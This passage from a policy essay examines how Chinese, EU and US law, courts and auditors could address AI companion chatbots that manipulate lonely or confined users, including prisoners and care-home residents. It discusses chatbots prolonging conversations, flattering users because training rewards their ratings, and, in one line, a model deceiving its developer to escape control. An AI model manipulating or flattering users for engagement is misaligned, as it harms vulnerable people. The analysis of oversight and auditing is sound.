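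Other rules cover particular tactics. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. This would rule out many of the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must remind people how long they have been talking. They may not offer minors virtual partners or family members.

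Article 16 forbids providers from training on conversation data that contains sensitive personal information unless the user has given separate consent or another law allows it. This could exclude a conversation about depression, but it might not cover a complaint about an unreliable friend, which can reveal loneliness without containing anything legally sensitive. Data used with consent can also still be unmoderated, because a user can agree to training and then give a thumbs-up to harmful advice.

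Article 11 requires providers to clean, label and regularly inspect training data, but it does not specify a test for ratings that reward manipulation, so a conventional content filter might be enough to comply.

Providers must submit a safety assessment when they launch a service, when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and on some other occasions. It must cover how they process training data, how long people use the service and how they respond to users in crisis. Provincial regulators review these assessments every year and can inspect a provider that hasn't done one properly. The rules require network logs, but not old checkpoints.

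Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the fines at 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $30,000). These amounts are small for a large company, but regulators can also order it to stop the service. The law firm thinks the rules probably don't apply to providers outside China or services for internal use. A chatbot available only on a hospital ward might therefore be exempt, because its patients are arguably not "the public".

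In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) object that the rules classify vulnerable groups by a single criterion. The rules give minors and older people specific protections, but a depressed 40-year-old mostly has to rely on the general ones. 董 and 汪 propose taking users' mental state into account and testing services for risk in advance.

### The United States

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, is narrower. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, without including personal information. People injured by a violation can sue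 for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

None of this forbids emotional manipulation or restricts training on conversations. An early draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging greater engagement, but legislators removed that provision. A company could therefore comply with SB 243 and still train on the man's thumbs-up.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law and can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Intent isn't part of this test. Confinement should strengthen a case, because a resident with access to only one chatbot can't avoid harm by switching. However, people without a commercial relationship to the provider may not count as its consumers.

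In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots work. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, use conversations and test for harm to children. The agency can demand such reports without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, and an inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing. An inquiry about security or competition might never cover users' ratings.

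The FTC has also required companies to delete models. In 2021, it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial-recognition models built with users' photos. That remedy could matter after a sale such as Character.AI's, which includes the company's models.

The best-known state laws on advanced AI concern catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. If a chatbot harmed a thousand lonely people in separate conversations, the harm would not easily fit this definition, because there would be no single incident. The law covers deception only when a model deceives its own developer to escape control. New York's RAISE Act is also about catastrophic harm. Even a thorough independent audit of such risks could leave out harm to lonely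 users.

### What courts can order

A plaintiff in a US lawsuit can ask for any unprivileged material that is relevant to the claim and proportionate to the case. If the plaintiff claims that training made a chatbot manipulative, this could include ratings, reward-model scores and checkpoints. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. But if the parties settle early, the public may never learn what the records contained.

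Courts can order AI companies to hand over millions of user conversations. In a copyright case, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of Claude conversations. If ChatGPT's rate were similar, the sample would include about 15,000 such conversations. But the publishers wanted to know whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and no one can tell from transcripts without ratings which replies users rewarded.

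The next table compares what each route could yield. None of these laws mentions reward models or checkpoints, so the last column depends on how authorities and courts interpret their general powers.

| Who asks | Prompts and transcripts | Ratings and other training data | Reward models and checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU market surveillance authority | If needed to check compliance | If needed to check compliance | Probably, as technical information |
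| Chinese regulator | Probably, during an inspection | A report on how the provider processed them, and possibly more | Unclear |
| FTC | By legal order | By legal order | By legal order |
| Party to a US lawsuit | If relevant and proportionate | If relevant and proportionate | If relevant and proportionate |
| California, through SB 243 reports | No | No | No |
| User in the EU | Only their own conversations | Only their own data | No |

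None of these powers can recover checkpoints that a company has already deleted.

### Is consent free in confinement?

Many of these rules let a company use data if the person agrees. In a prison, hospital or care home, agreement may mean very little. The GDPR does not treat consent as free if people can't refuse without being worse off, and it warns against relying on it where there is a clear imbalance of power.

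US rules on research with prisoners offer a more detailed standard. They cover research that certain federal agencies conduct or fund, so they usually wouldn't apply to a company training a commercial chatbot. They are still a useful comparison because they address when a prisoner can freely consent.

| Rule for research on prisoners | What it would mean for training a prison chatbot |
|---|---|
| The benefits must not be so great that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks | Access to the chatbot must not depend on agreeing to training |
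| The risks must be ones that volunteers outside prison would accept | Prisoners should be able to refuse training as easily as other customers |
| Parole boards must not consider participation, and prisoners must be told this | Staff must not see who agreed, or use it against those who refused |
| The review board must include a prisoner or a suitable representative | Someone who represents prisoners should help approve the training |

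By this standard, Securus's recordings of prisoners' calls are a poor model of consent. But a complete ban on training with prisoners' data would leave them with a chatbot trained only on people outside, which might serve them badly, and would exclude any prisoners who want to help improve it. The Belmont Report, which set out the principles behind US research ethics in 1979, described the same dilemma: prisoners should not lose the chance to volunteer, but prison may subtly coerce them into doing so.

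Hospital patients may be in pain, confused or afraid of annoying the staff who care for them, even if they aren't necessarily under such pressure. Some care-home residents can't understand what training involves. A relative with legal authority can decide for them, but that relative may be the person whose visits the chatbot is discouraging. Someone independent of both the operator and the family would be a better safeguard.

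The EU's protection for these groups is uneven. Article 5(1)(b) will often cover care-home residents because of their age or disability. It may not cover a patient with a broken leg, because the Commission treats disability as a long-term impairment. Its coverage of prisoners is less clear. Imprisonment is a legal status, and the Commission mentions legal status when it explains what counts as a specific social or economic situation, but it doesn't list prisoners among its examples.

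Even freely given consent covers only the person who gives it. If ten residents agree to training and give flattering answers high ratings, the new model may also flatter an eleventh who refused. Operators therefore need to check the ratings and test the model for manipulation even if everyone whose data they use has agreed.

### How can auditors read private conversations?

The conversations that would best reveal manipulation are also the ones people would least want a stranger to read. Deleting them quickly protects users but can destroy evidence. From May to September 2025, a court order in the copyright case made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted, although those users were not involved in the dispute.

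Auditors can begin without private data by running paired-user tests with invented users. If they find a problem, they can ask real users to donate transcripts, as participants in Moore and colleagues' study did. Donors may differ from other users, though, and someone who depends on a chatbot may not want to help investigate it.

A company can also use a language model to grade conversations and give auditors only the totals. People still have to check some of the grades, so the company would need consent to share a small sample, or a secure room where auditors can read conversations but not copy them. The company could still leave out the worst conversations. It can make this harder by giving the auditor a digital fingerprint of the whole dataset before learning what the auditor will examine, because any later change to the dataset would alter the fingerprint. However, the auditor couldn't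 tell from the fingerprint whether the dataset was complete to begin with.

Removing names protects privacy better in a large sample than on a small ward, where staff may recognise a resident from a remark about her daughter's divorce. Publishing only totals helps, but comparing the totals from before and after somebody leaves can still reveal that person's data.

Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise to each total. If nobody contributes more than $m$ conversations, a common version adds noise to the count of harmful conversations with a standard deviation of

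$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,m}{\varepsilon},$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy. With $m = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is about 71 conversations. For 20,000 users with 50 conversations each, the noise changes the measured rate of harm by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. For a ward of 20 residents who talk just as much, it changes the rate by about 7 points, which could hide a serious problem.

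Auditors could combine results from many wards that use the same model. That would reduce the effect of noise, but it could hide manipulation on a single ward whose operator had trained its own version.
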